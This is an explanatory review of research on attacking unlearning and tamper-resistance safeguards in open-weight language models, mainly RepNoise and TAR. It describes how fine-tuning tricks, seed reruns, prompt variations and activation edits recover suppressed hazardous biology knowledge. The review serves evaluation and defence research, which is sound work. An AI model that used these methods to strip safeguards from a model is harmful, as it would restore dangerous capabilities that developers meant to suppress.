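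Qi and colleagues reproduced the published harmfulness scores with shuffling off, using the same model, code, data, training settings and classifier as Rosati and colleagues. When they turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times, the published scores still fell within the range of results, but the range was wide. At the two higher learning rates, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-chat after the same attack. Rosati and colleagues had reported scores of about 0.1 for RepNoise and 0.47 to 0.74 for the undefended model.

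TAR had the same problem. The group reran three attacks from the original TAR paper with the developers' code, again using five different seeds. The paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised WMDP accuracy only to about 45%. In the new runs, the best seed for each attack exceeded 60%. The undefended model scored about 71%, and before the attacks the TAR model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

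An attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best model. Suppose a single run breaks the defence 30% of the time (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A developer who runs the attack once will usually see it fail, and an attacker who runs it five times will usually succeed.

### The attacker's software

The results also depended on the training code. Qi and colleagues repeated the RepNoise attacks with a widely used training library instead of the RepNoise developers' own code, keeping the model, data and training settings the same. The attacks became more successful and more consistent, and the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one.

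The group found a mistake in the RepNoise code that may explain part of the difference. Programs usually train on several texts at once and fill out the shorter ones with padding, tokens that carry no meaning. The code counted the model's errors on the padding and the questions, when it should have counted only errors on the harmful answers. Some of the attack's training therefore went into predicting padding, which would have weakened the attack and made the defence look stronger.

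The data had two other problems. About 75% of the questions in the RepNoise test set also appeared in the data that Rosati and colleagues had used to train the defence and to attack it. This overlap could have helped the defence, the attack or both. The collection also often lists the same question several times with different answers and labels, but the RepNoise filter relied on single labels, so it may have treated some harmless examples as harmful. Qi and colleagues kept the original data for their main comparison so that a change in the data could not explain the new results.

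The standard library also made attacks on TAR generally more stable, as did changing the training settings. One of the original attacks on TAR succeeded in only some runs, but a variant that differed in only two training settings recovered most of the accuracy every time, even with the developers' own code. The variant took the same number of steps and about the same amount of computation, so it stayed within the limits the developers had set for an attacker.

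Low-rank fine-tuning was another such change. The TAR developers had reported in their original release that it largely broke the defence, and Qi and colleagues confirmed this. The result was easy to miss because only two of the 28 attacks in the release were low-rank, and the main table gave the average over all of them. If those two attacks had raised accuracy from 28% to 70% and the other 26 had done nothing, the average would have risen by only three points. Twenty of the 28 attacks also used the same training text with different settings, so the attacks were less varied than their number suggests.

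### Why TAR had seemed to hold

At each step of fine-tuning, the program calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's error, and moves the weights a little in that direction. If the gradient is extremely large, the weights can move too far and the model stops working properly.

Qi and colleagues tracked the error and the size of the gradient during the attacks that TAR sometimes withstood. In the first few steps, the gradients were enormous and the error jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that the oversized changes damaged the model, so the attacker spent the rest of the run trying to teach biology to a broken model. The first version of the paper, for which they were already testing the corrected model, adds that this fits TAR's objective. TAR trains a model to make nearly random predictions after an attack, and a model with damaged weights makes such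 predictions.

If this explanation is right, an attacker who keeps the early steps stable should succeed. The variant with the two changed settings did: the jump in error largely disappeared, the error fell smoothly towards zero, and the WMDP score recovered in every run. The group cautiously concludes that TAR's protection may depend on fine-tuning being unstable at the start.

TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, saw the same behaviour as a sign that the defence was working. In one example, they fine-tuned a TAR model on hazardous text for 1,000 steps, and the attacker's error never fell below 7. An error of 7 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1,100. The entropy, which TAR trains the model to keep high, also stayed close to its maximum for roughly the first 200 steps. The same attack on a model treated with LLMU, an older unlearning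 method, needed fewer than 20 steps to reduce the error to the level at which WMDP accuracy recovers.

They also varied the length of the attacks that TAR rehearses during training, from 8 steps to 64. With longer rehearsed attacks, the error stayed higher and took longer to fall. They take this to mean that a developer can increase robustness by using more computation.

The two groups largely agree about what happens in these runs. As Tamirisa and colleagues say, an attack that ruins the model has failed, and the attacker has to keep the model useful. But the safeguard protects the model only if the attacker can't avoid ruining it, and Qi and colleagues found that a small change was enough to avoid this. Training against longer simulated attacks doesn't remove that weakness if it produces the same kind of instability.

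The group studied how TAR disrupted fine-tuning and designed the variant to avoid that disruption, which makes it an adaptive attack in the sense used for image classifiers. Testing TAR against a longer list of standard attacks might have missed this weakness.

### Recovery from harmless data

The attack with stable early steps used TAR's own forget set, which contains biology text the model was supposed to forget. The attack's success refutes a claim of tamper resistance, but the model could have relearned some of the answers from that text. To test whether the knowledge had remained in the defended models, Qi and colleagues also trained them on text that should not have contained it.

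Training a model protected by RepNoise on either of two sets of only 100 examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions, as measured on three collections of such questions. One set taught the model to take on a more obedient persona, and the other consisted of ordinary questions and answers. Neither contained a harmful request. The attacks took about as much computation as the original attacks.

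The attack with only harmless examples is better evidence about RepNoise than the attacks with harmful data, which raise the harmfulness score even of a network with random weights. The model had no harmful text to imitate, so its harmful answers had to draw on what was already in the weights. This result makes it hard to defend Rosati and colleagues' description of their method as removing information about harmful representations.

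Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on the retain set, which contains knowledge TAR is supposed to preserve. Accuracy on WMDP biology largely recovered, whether they used the developers' code or the standard library. This suggested to them that the information may still have been in the model.

The TAR experiment is less conclusive than the one Łucki and colleagues had run on RMU with ten harmless examples. The TAR retain set has 42,426 passages, all from a collection that the developers had filtered for relevance to biology. A language model labelled each passage as cell biology or not, and the passages labelled as not cell biology became the retain set, so some relevant facts could have slipped through. However, Llama-3-8B had already been trained on far more biology during pretraining, and this text alone seems unlikely to have taught a model with almost none of the relevant knowledge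 to score nearly as well as the original. Most of the gain probably came from old knowledge becoming accessible again.

### Damage to other abilities

Qi and colleagues confirmed Tamirisa and colleagues' finding that the biology defence lowers MMLU accuracy. They also gave the models tests that require writing out an answer. The table shows the results before any tampering.

| Test | Undefended model | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
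|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| MATH (harder mathematics problems) | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| TruthfulQA (truthful and informative answers) | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
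| Sorry-Bench (harmful requests the model complied with) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests the model complied with) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The corrected model lost about 11 points on MMLU but almost all of its ability to solve school mathematics problems. Qi and colleagues found that it often answered questions in these tests with nonsense. MMLU does not detect this because it never requires the model to write a sentence. A developer who relies on MMLU to check for side effects could therefore release a model that is close to useless for many ordinary purposes.

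The TAR models were very sensitive to small differences in how a prompt began, so Qi and colleagues tried two formats and reported whichever gave the defended model the better result. On GSM8K, the defended model scored 0.1% with the less favourable format, while the undefended model scored above 70% with either.

The last two rows concern safety. Sorry-Bench has 450 harmful requests. The undefended model complied with about 100 of them, and TAR-Bio-v2 complied with about 145. TAR-Bio was meant to suppress dangerous biology knowledge, but even without an attack, it made the model more willing to help with harmful requests in general. Qi and colleagues say the additional training probably made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training. Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect.

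Part of the damage comes from how strongly the developers applied the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues report a version in which the tamper-resistance part of the training objective had a quarter of the weight. It scored 62.5% on the unrelated MMLU subjects, nearly eight points more than the released version, but average WMDP accuracy after attacks rose from 35.2% to 39.9%. They describe this as a trade-off that a developer can adjust. They report only multiple-choice accuracy for the lighter version, so it is unclear whether it could still do arithmetic or write a program.

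### The developers' replies

Qi and colleagues had finished testing TAR-Bio-v1 and found that changing the prompt format recovered much of its WMDP knowledge. In October 2024, the TAR developers independently released TAR-Bio-v2, trained on retain data with forget-set material removed. At the developers' request, Qi and colleagues used the new model for their main results. Changing the prompt format no longer recovered the knowledge, but the new model gave more garbled answers to harmless biology questions than the old one.

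Tamirisa and colleagues also replied in the appendix that describes their two errors and limits the claim to 500 steps. They averaged each new result over three runs with different seeds, and they stress that TAR trains against attacks of only 64 steps, so 500 steps is well beyond its training.

The attacks by Qi and colleagues ran for 1,000 steps, well within the 5,000 claimed in the original release but beyond the revised claim, so they do not directly refute the revised claim. The practical difference is small, because an attacker only has to run the program for twice as long as the revised claim covers. The appendix on the corrected implementation also does not discuss the unstable early steps or the poor results in mathematics and programming. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that future work could easily fix the uneven resistance to low-rank fine-tuning and to some learning rates by patching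 each weakness. That may work for weaknesses a developer finds before release.

The exchange was cooperative. Qi and colleagues checked their versions of both methods with the developers and thank Domenic Rosati of the RepNoise team and three of the TAR developers for comments on the manuscript. In the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues in turn thank five members of the Princeton and Google group. They presented the revised version at the same 2025 conference as the re-test. Rosati later joined other researchers in a 2025 paper that recommends tampering attacks for more rigorous evaluation of language models. The RepNoise team had already acknowledged in its original paper that the defence failed at higher learning rates and with more data, but the new tests showed that it could also fail within the range where it was supposed to work.

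### Whether the defences still raise the cost

Qi and colleagues credit both teams with an early attempt at a hard problem. They think the methods could improve and may already make some attacks harder. A safeguard that fails against a determined attacker could still prevent accidental removal when people fine-tune a model on harmless data. RepNoise did not do so in the test with 100 harmless examples, but another defence might. Qi and colleagues mainly ask developers to say exactly which kinds of tampering a safeguard is supposed to resist.

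TAR appears to add little to the computation an attack requires. Qi and colleagues estimate that a typical 1,000-step attack took about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, though this figure is only accurate to an order of magnitude because their tool does not count every operation. At an assumed 10¹⁴ operations per second, a processor would need about two and a half hours. Five attempts would take about half a day, and an attacker who knew how to keep the early steps stable would need only one. Attacking an undefended model takes less computation, but the difference would hardly matter to someone planning a serious attack.

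Skill may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. A person who copies a standard fine-tuning recipe might ruin a TAR model, see it produce nonsense and give up. Someone with more experience would probably recognize unstable training and know how to deal with it. This kind of protection also weakens once researchers publish the cause of the instability.

Qi and colleagues tested only fine-tuning attacks, so their results do not show how much effort other attacks would take. Neither defence was designed to resist these, and any estimate of the effort an attacker needs has to include them.

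## What a lower score on a hazardous-knowledge test shows

Unlearning with RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions of WMDP from 64% to 30%. A model can still have the knowledge after such a drop, as attacks in 2024 showed. The drop has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What has happened | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gone | The weights no longer contain the facts | The score stays low in every format and after fine-tuning on text that cannot teach the answers, while neighbouring subjects are intact |
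| Knowledge hidden | The facts are in the weights, but something blocks them | The score returns after harmless fine-tuning, after removal of a direction from the activations, or after RTT (retraining on some facts and testing on others) |
| Output disrupted | Anything related to the subject makes the model break down | The model also writes nonsense about harmless questions in the same field |
| Answer format not followed | The model does not give a letter where the test expects one | The score rises when someone changes the format or reads the full answer |

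More than one explanation can apply to the same model. For example, RMU hides knowledge by disrupting the activations, so an RMU model fits two rows of the table.

### The same questions in a chat format

The standard WMDP test presents each question as plain text and compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout, with special markers around each turn, and a model may behave differently inside and outside that layout.

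Qi and colleagues asked the first TAR model, TAR-Bio-v1, the WMDP biology questions in Llama 3's chat format. The model mostly wrote free text that did not begin with a letter, so comparing the four answer letters could have misjudged it. GPT-4o and, separately, human readers determined from the full answer which option the model had chosen. Accuracy was above 45% by either method, compared with about 25% in the standard format, with no change to the model's weights.

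The likely cause is the contaminated retain data. Its instructions and answers resemble a chat, so the training may have protected the knowledge particularly in that setting. The corrected TAR-Bio-v2 showed no such rise.

Qi and colleagues say that WMDP accuracy can sometimes be uncorrelated with whether a model has truly unlearned certain categories of weapons knowledge. Their main evidence is the chat-format result and the corrected model's recovery after fine-tuning on its own retain set. They suggest that a model might lose the ability to produce the right letter but still be able to give the answer in free text. The evidence consists of individual cases rather than a correlation measured over many models, so it shows that a model can score at the guessing level and still have the knowledge, but not that the score carries no information.

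The problem is not unique to TAR. Łucki and colleagues tested intermediate versions of Zephyr-7B with and without the chat template while training it to refuse questions about hazardous biology.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Biology score in chat layout | Biology score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| Refusal training in chat layout | 28.7% | 46.8% |
| Refusal training without chat layout, version A | 61.7% | 45.9% |
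| Refusal training without chat layout, version B | 38.2% | 26.2% |

Testing only in the layout used for training would have overestimated the effect each time. For their final model, Łucki and colleagues put half the training examples in the chat layout, and the scores with and without that layout then differed by only about two points. Attack results also depended on the layout. With one computer-optimized addition to the prompt, accuracy was 51.4% in the chat layout and 31.2% without the layout.

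### Nonsense about harmless biology

To see how TAR affected ordinary biology, Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured how fluent the answers were. They used perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/n)·Σ ln p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>))

for an answer of n tokens, where p is the probability that a language model, here the older GPT-2, gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 4 means that GPT-2 was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens. The answers of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average perplexity of 3.8. TAR-Bio-v1 reached 5.0 and TAR-Bio-v2 16.4.

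Perplexity measures only how predictable a text is, so a correct but unusual answer could also score high. But the original model's answers to the same questions had a perplexity of 3.8, and Qi and colleagues found that the defended model often wrote nonsense. This makes TAR-Bio-v2's low WMDP score hard to interpret. A model that fails at elementary biology would probably do badly on questions about dangerous viruses whether or not its weights still contained knowledge about them.

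Low scores on tests of written answers can also reflect damage to the model rather than forgetting. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model whose output became incomprehensible after gradient ascent. Its scores on the usual metrics fell almost to zero, which would ordinarily count as success. The paper proposes having a language model rate the answers from 0 to 5, based on whether they are intelligible and whether they differ clearly from the original ones. The second check matters because NPO tends to move probability from the forgotten answer to closely related wording, so the model may still say much the same thing in other words.

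### What prompts alone can recover

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) examined RMU and the older method LLMU mainly with black-box tests, which use only prompts. They applied about 40 variations to each question. Some placed five solved questions from an unrelated subject, such as law or physics, before the question. Others added filler text, replaced technical terms with common words, turned the question into a poem or translated it into one of eleven languages.

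They reported accuracy over all questions and over only the questions the model answered. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of questions answered. The table shows their results for WMDP biology. Its last column comes from a separate test in which they fine-tuned the models on ordinary web pages for 1,000 steps.

| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Share answered | Correct among answered | Best prompt variation | After fine-tuning on web pages |
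|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 27% | 68.9% | 25.4% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 37% | 39.1% | 29.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 5% | 59.4% | 37.4% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 36% | 29.6% | 21.3% | 72.0% |

Several scores after unlearning are far below 25%, which is about what a model would get by guessing if it had lost the knowledge but still picked an option. Scores that low suggest that something other than lost knowledge lowered them. Here the models usually gave no answer.

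LLMU models rarely answered, but their answers were right far more often than chance. The LLMU version of Zephyr was slightly more accurate on the questions it answered than the original Zephyr was on the whole test. Those may have been the easier questions, so the result is weak evidence about the rest. RMU models answered more often but did little better than guessing, which is consistent with RMU scrambling the activations behind the answer.

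Doshi and Cooper Stickland report that simple changes to the prompt increased accuracy more than tenfold, and by as much as 1,750%. The largest increase was on cybersecurity questions in Farsi, where the LLMU version of Llama went from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had not been answering can rise from 1% to 25% just by starting to guess, without any retained knowledge. Picking the best of 40 variations also inflates the score somewhat. The same model's 37.4% on biology questions in Hindi is better evidence of retained knowledge because it is well above chance.

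Changing the scoring method raised the score about as much as the best attack did. The RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues released, which Łucki and colleagues also tested, scored 14.6% when an unanswered question counted as wrong and 29.9% when the testers took the most probable of the four letters as its answer. The best of the 40 prompt variations raised the first figure to 29.3%.

Fine-tuning on web pages restored almost all of the lost score, in most cases within 100 steps, and both Llama models ended slightly above their original scores. Doshi and Cooper Stickland took this as strong evidence that the two methods install a filter in front of the knowledge. Their black-box tests alone would not have shown this, because even the best prompts left Zephyr's RMU version 37 points below the original model, which someone could easily have read as mostly successful removal.

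Łucki and colleagues show why prompts fail so often. They tried to confuse the RMU model by inserting stray characters into the questions. Inserting them at regular intervals hardly changed the WMDP score. When they used the model's activations to find the words that triggered the disturbance and altered only those, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model on the altered questions. Both attacks changed only the text, but the successful one needed access to the model's activations to find which words to change. Łucki and colleagues conclude that black-box evaluations are insufficient for unlearning, since its aim is to change what the weights contain.

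Doshi and Cooper Stickland also checked for general damage, choosing only models that scored above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. Yet Zephyr's perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 7.9 to about 30,000 after the model unlearned WMDP material with LLMU, compared with 8.5 after RMU. As in the tests of TAR, MMLU did not detect severe damage to a model's ability to handle ordinary text.

### Why the cybersecurity scores are hard to read

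Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 42.6% in cybersecurity, only 17.6 points above guessing, and 64.4% in biology, 39.4 points above guessing. A three-point shift from a change in format is therefore 17% of the range between guessing and the original score in cybersecurity, but 8% in biology.

Scores on these tests can be unstable. Łucki and colleagues found that NPO lowered the cybersecurity score by 9.9 points, from 42.6% to 32.7%. When they then removed directions from the NPO model's activations, it scored 23.4% without the chat layout and 34.1% with it. This 10.7-point difference was larger than the effect of unlearning. The attack without the chat layout also severely damaged the model's general abilities.

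The results for the two refusal-trained models are more troubling. One was trained to refuse biology questions and the other to refuse cybersecurity questions. On the biology test, the first scored 27.6% and the second 57.0%, but on the cybersecurity test they scored 33.5% and 33.7%. Refusal training on biology therefore lowered the cybersecurity score about as much as refusal training on cybersecurity did. A tester who saw only the second model's drop on the cybersecurity test would have credited it to the cybersecurity training, though much of it may have come from general damage or a broad tendency to refuse.

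The test results would be easier to interpret with a stronger original model, because its score could fall further. On the small models in these experiments, a ten-point drop in the cybersecurity score gives little basis for comparing methods, and a five-point recovery gives even less.

### Questions that give away their answers

The accuracy that attackers recover can also be misleading, because multiple-choice questions often contain clues unrelated to the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data with most text about dangerous biology removed. They found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. When they gave three larger models only the four options, without the question, one still chose correctly 54.7% of the time.

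A model with no hazardous knowledge could therefore score in the 40s, rather than the 25% expected from guessing, if it had learned the right shortcuts. The length rule would give about the same score as three results from 2024, which are TAR-Bio-v1's score of just over 45% in the chat format and the NPO model's scores of 45.1% after orthogonalization and 46.0% with an optimized prefix. These scores don't prove that the models used shortcuts, but they are weaker evidence of retained knowledge than they look. For TAR-Bio-v1, the contaminated data are a more specific explanation. The RMU model's 64.7% after orthogonalization is too high for the length rule to explain.

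Shortcuts also make a low score harder to interpret. If Zephyr-7B relied partly on shortcuts before unlearning, a version that had lost only its hazardous knowledge should still score above 25%, the level expected from guessing. A score near 25% could then mean that unlearning disrupted how the model handles the questions, and did not just remove facts.

O'Brien and colleagues changed the test in two ways:

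- They dropped the questions that the three models could answer from the options alone. This left 868 of the 1,273 biology questions, still in multiple-choice form.
- They built a set of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. The tester measures how improbable the model finds each option as an answer to the question, corrects for the option's length, and counts the least improbable one as the choice. Questions that need all the options in view, such as those with "all of the above", are left out.

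The second set is a cloze test, named after exercises in which a reader fills in a gap. The comparison model, trained on unfiltered data, scored a little over 50% on the original questions, 43.0% on the 868 questions and 36.3% on the cloze test. A model trained on strictly filtered data scored 35.4% on the 868 questions and 24.4% on the cloze test. Even after the cleaning, the multiple-choice format let a model that should know little score about ten points above chance.

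One of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks supports the same reading. They adjusted the internal activations of filtered models to make them answer a small set of questions correctly, then tested them on others. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but did not work on the cloze test. They suspect that it taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. In another experiment, training on deliberately false biology documents often raised the models' scores. They suggest that the documents familiarized the models with biological concepts in a way that helped them exploit clues in the test. If so, a rising WMDP score does not always mean that knowledge has returned, even when the training text contained no correct answers.

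The relearning experiments of 2024 came before the cloze test. Training on ten harmless examples raised the RMU model's biology score by 31.7 points, and some of that gain might have been the return of ordinary test-taking skill. Because the score returned nearly to its original level, the model probably regained both the shortcuts and the knowledge that had produced it. A cloze test before and after the attack would show how much of the gain was knowledge.

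The cloze test leaves little room for a score to fall. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only about 11 points above chance on it, a narrower range than the one that made the cybersecurity results hard to interpret. A tester who wants fewer shortcuts therefore needs a more knowledgeable model to get interpretable results.

### A recovered score and a usable model

Someone who wants to misuse a model needs it to write correct, usable answers without four options to choose from. The optimized prefixes got the RMU model to converse normally, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

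Łucki and colleagues examined this gap with 24 prefixes that restored different amounts of accuracy. With each prefix, the RMU model wrote 50 tokens after every question, and they measured the text's fluency by its perplexity under the original Zephyr-7B. Up to an accuracy of about 40%, more accurate prefixes tended to produce more fluent text. Above that, higher accuracy no longer went with more fluent text. The most fluent text came from prefixes with a wide range of accuracies, but not from the most accurate ones.

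A model can therefore give fluent answers that are wrong, or write gibberish and still rank the right option first on a multiple-choice question. An automated judge that looks for confident, cooperative answers may count an attack as successful when the model is making things up. Łucki and colleagues apply this warning to jailbreak research in general, since researchers often score jailbreaks by matching keywords or by asking another model to judge them.

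Their observation about wrong and overconfident answers concerns models attacked through prefixes, not models restored by fine-tuning. But fine-tuning does not guarantee usable answers either. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the RMU model regained most of its multiple-choice accuracy after relearning, but its written answers remained poor.

Even correct written answers would not show that a model could help with a biological attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such help may also require interpreting images or using tools over many steps, which WMDP does not test.

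If a developer claims that unlearning removed knowledge from the weights, a recovery in multiple-choice accuracy is a serious objection even if the recovered model writes badly, because it suggests that the knowledge was still there. The same recovery is much weaker evidence that the model has become dangerous. An attacker would still need to restore the model's ability to write correct text, and the original model would have to have been capable enough to be worth restoring.

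### From a low score to a claim of removal

On its own, a drop from 64% to 30% shows only that the model now does much worse on these questions, in this format, with this way of reading its answers. That matters to a company whose users can only type prompts, especially if the score also stays low in other formats and languages. It is of little use for judging an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can do what Doshi and Cooper Stickland did with ordinary web pages.

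Before claiming that a model has lost hazardous knowledge, a developer has to rule out disruption and format effects as causes of the lower score. The developer needs to ask the questions both inside and outside the chat layout, read the model's full answers as well as its multiple-choice letters, use questions that aren't obviously about hazardous topics, and have the model write about harmless topics close to the forgotten ones. These checks take little effort and don't require changing the weights.

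The harder part is to search for hidden knowledge by fine-tuning on text that cannot contain the answers, including RTT on independent facts, and by altering activations in ways suited to the unlearning method. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), which compares ten unlearning methods, warns that task-level scores can be misleading. Its tests include fine-tuning the unlearned model on the whole forget set, but this can also teach the model the facts again.

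Barez and colleagues warn that concentrating on a few measures can lead testers to neglect other ways unlearning fails in practice. If a score stays low under every attack tried, the developer can say that none of those attacks brought the knowledge back, which is a much stronger claim than a drop on the benchmark supports. The model might still work out the dangerous information from the harmless knowledge it kept.

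## 2025 and 2026: stronger ways to evaluate safeguards

Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise and TAR by making small changes to the developers' own tests, then advised researchers on how to test a safeguard and what to claim from the results. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers built benchmarks that follow parts of this advice. OpenAI measured how dangerous one of its own open-weight models could become, and two groups proposed rules for developers who plan to release weights.

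### Claims with stated limits

Qi and colleagues argue that developers should first state what a safeguard is meant to withstand, whether accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, a listed set of modifications, or any attacker at all. Within those limits, developers should test thoroughly by working out how the defence takes effect, designing attacks for it, and running each attack with several random seeds. They should also measure safety in more than one way and check a wide range of the model's other abilities for damage. Their reports should emphasize the worst result over the average, which in TAR's case obscured the low-rank attacks that succeeded.

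Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the 15-minute rating for safes, which specifies the attacker's skill and tools as well as the time. An equivalent claim for a model, with invented figures, might be that a skilled engineer who fine-tunes it on public biology papers cannot raise its WMDP biology score above 35% within 1,000 steps, even in the worst of five runs per setting. Readers can tell that this claim doesn't cover pruning or an attacker who trains for 10,000 steps.

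Unlike a burglar who opens one safe and leaves the others shut, someone who strips a model of its safeguards can publish the stripped copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organizations. They point out that an ordinary user needs no skill once a professional team has released a modified version. A claim about safeguards on open-weight models therefore has to hold against the most capable attacker who is likely to try, even if most users could not carry out the attack themselves.

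### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Most papers before 2025 tested one defence against a few attacks. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared many defences and attacks under the same conditions. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters, and made it unlearn hazardous biology with eight methods. These were gradient difference, RMU, RMU combined with latent adversarial training (LAT, which disturbs the activations during training), RepNoise, TAR, ELM, representation rerouting (RR) and PB&J. For each method they kept eight copies of the model, taken at even intervals during training. With the model that TAR's developers had released, this made 65 models.

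They attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and each had to find wording that worked for any question, so that a higher score would reflect the model's knowledge rather than a trick for forcing one answer. The other six tampered with the model itself: two disturbed its internal activations, one pruned weights, one fine-tuned it on ordinary text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one with a low-rank correction and one by changing all the weights.

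To compare the methods, Che and colleagues combined the intended loss of knowledge and the unintended loss of usefulness in an unlearning score:

S(M′) = ([W(M) − W(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)]) / (W(M) − W<sub>guess</sub>)

M is the original model and M′ is the unlearned one. W is accuracy on WMDP biology, and W<sub>guess</sub> is the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. U is a usefulness score that gives half its weight to MT-Bench, a conversation test, and a quarter each to MMLU and AGIEval, which are multiple-choice tests. The original model scores 0, and a model that has dropped to guessing on WMDP without any other damage scores 1.

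TAR lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.42, from 0.70 to 0.28, but it also lowered usefulness (U) by 0.38, from 0.65 to 0.27. Its score is (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45 ≈ 0.09. RR lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.44 and usefulness by only 0.01, so it scores 0.96. The table shows the highest-scoring copy for each method.

| Method | WMDP biology before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
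|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

Prompt attacks recovered at most 14 points of WMDP accuracy, while tampering recovered more than 30 points from every method that had left the model useful. The fine-tuning attacks used no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points, far more than the model could have learned from 64 passages in one step.

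TAR was the most resistant, but the defended models often struggled to write fluently. This result doesn't conflict with that of Qi and colleagues, who broke TAR using 1,000 steps rather than 16.

### How many kinds of robustness there are

A tester who can run only a few attacks would want to know how well the results predict a model's resistance to other attacks. One attack would be enough to rank all the models if robustness were a single quality, but every attack would need its own test if each exploited a different weakness.

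Che and colleagues examined this by applying principal component analysis to a table of how much each of the eleven attacks raised the WMDP accuracy of each of the 65 models. The analysis looks for a few combined scores that can reconstruct most of the table. Three scores accounted for 89% of the variation, whereas eleven unrelated attacks would have required many more. The most important score separated the two attacks that fine-tuned models on biology papers from all the others. Pruning and fine-tuning on ordinary text had effects similar to those of the simpler prompt attacks.

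The pattern may be less simple in a more varied collection of models. All 65 models came from one original model, and 64 of them came from eight training runs, so neighbouring copies would resemble each other anyway. Che and colleagues repeated the analysis on nine versions of Llama 3, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Three scores explained 96% of the variation among these models, but nine models can differ in at most eight independent ways.

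### Tampering tests for models that nobody can download

Che and colleagues also used tampering to estimate what unknown prompts could do to a model. Testers can't try every prompt, since there are more possible 20-token texts than particles in the known universe. But the developer of a closed model has its weights and can test it with stronger interventions than any user could apply. Che and colleagues compare this to designing buildings for several times the expected load.

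Milder and stronger tampering attacks turned out to be useful in different ways. The results of disturbing activations, pruning and fine-tuning on ordinary text rose and fell with the results of prompt attacks, so they helped to predict which models were more vulnerable. Fine-tuning on biology papers was a poorer guide to these differences, but the better of the two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It therefore gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. (One line in the paper's introduction has this the wrong way round and says that fine-tuning overestimates a model's robustness.)

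Colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack, kept secret from most of the team, on the same models. Pruning and fine-tuning on ordinary text still predicted its success, though less well than before, and the stronger fine-tuning attacks matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. In another analysis, the team predicted the worst prompt attack on each model from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and rose moderately, to 0.83, when tampering attacks could be included.

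For the nine refusal models, the researchers found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and ordinary prompt attacks, which they attribute to the small number of models. The tampering results did correlate well with those of a commercial attack by Haize Labs that spans several turns of conversation.

Fine-tuning results can greatly overstate the risk from a hosted model. For the RR model, the best fine-tuning attack reached 66% and the best prompt 28%. Fine-tuning defeated every useful model in the study, so the milder attacks are more informative for choosing between hosted models. The fine-tuning result directly measures the risk if someone steals the weights or if the company sells fine-tuning. Che and colleagues studied only models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and warn that other models may behave differently.

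### TamperBench: searching for the best attack

Che and colleagues used a few settings for each type of fine-tuning attack, but in the re-tests of RepNoise and TAR, the settings had often decided whether an attack succeeded. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes a search for good settings in the test. For each pair of a model and an attack, a program makes 40 attempts, using earlier results to choose which settings to try next.

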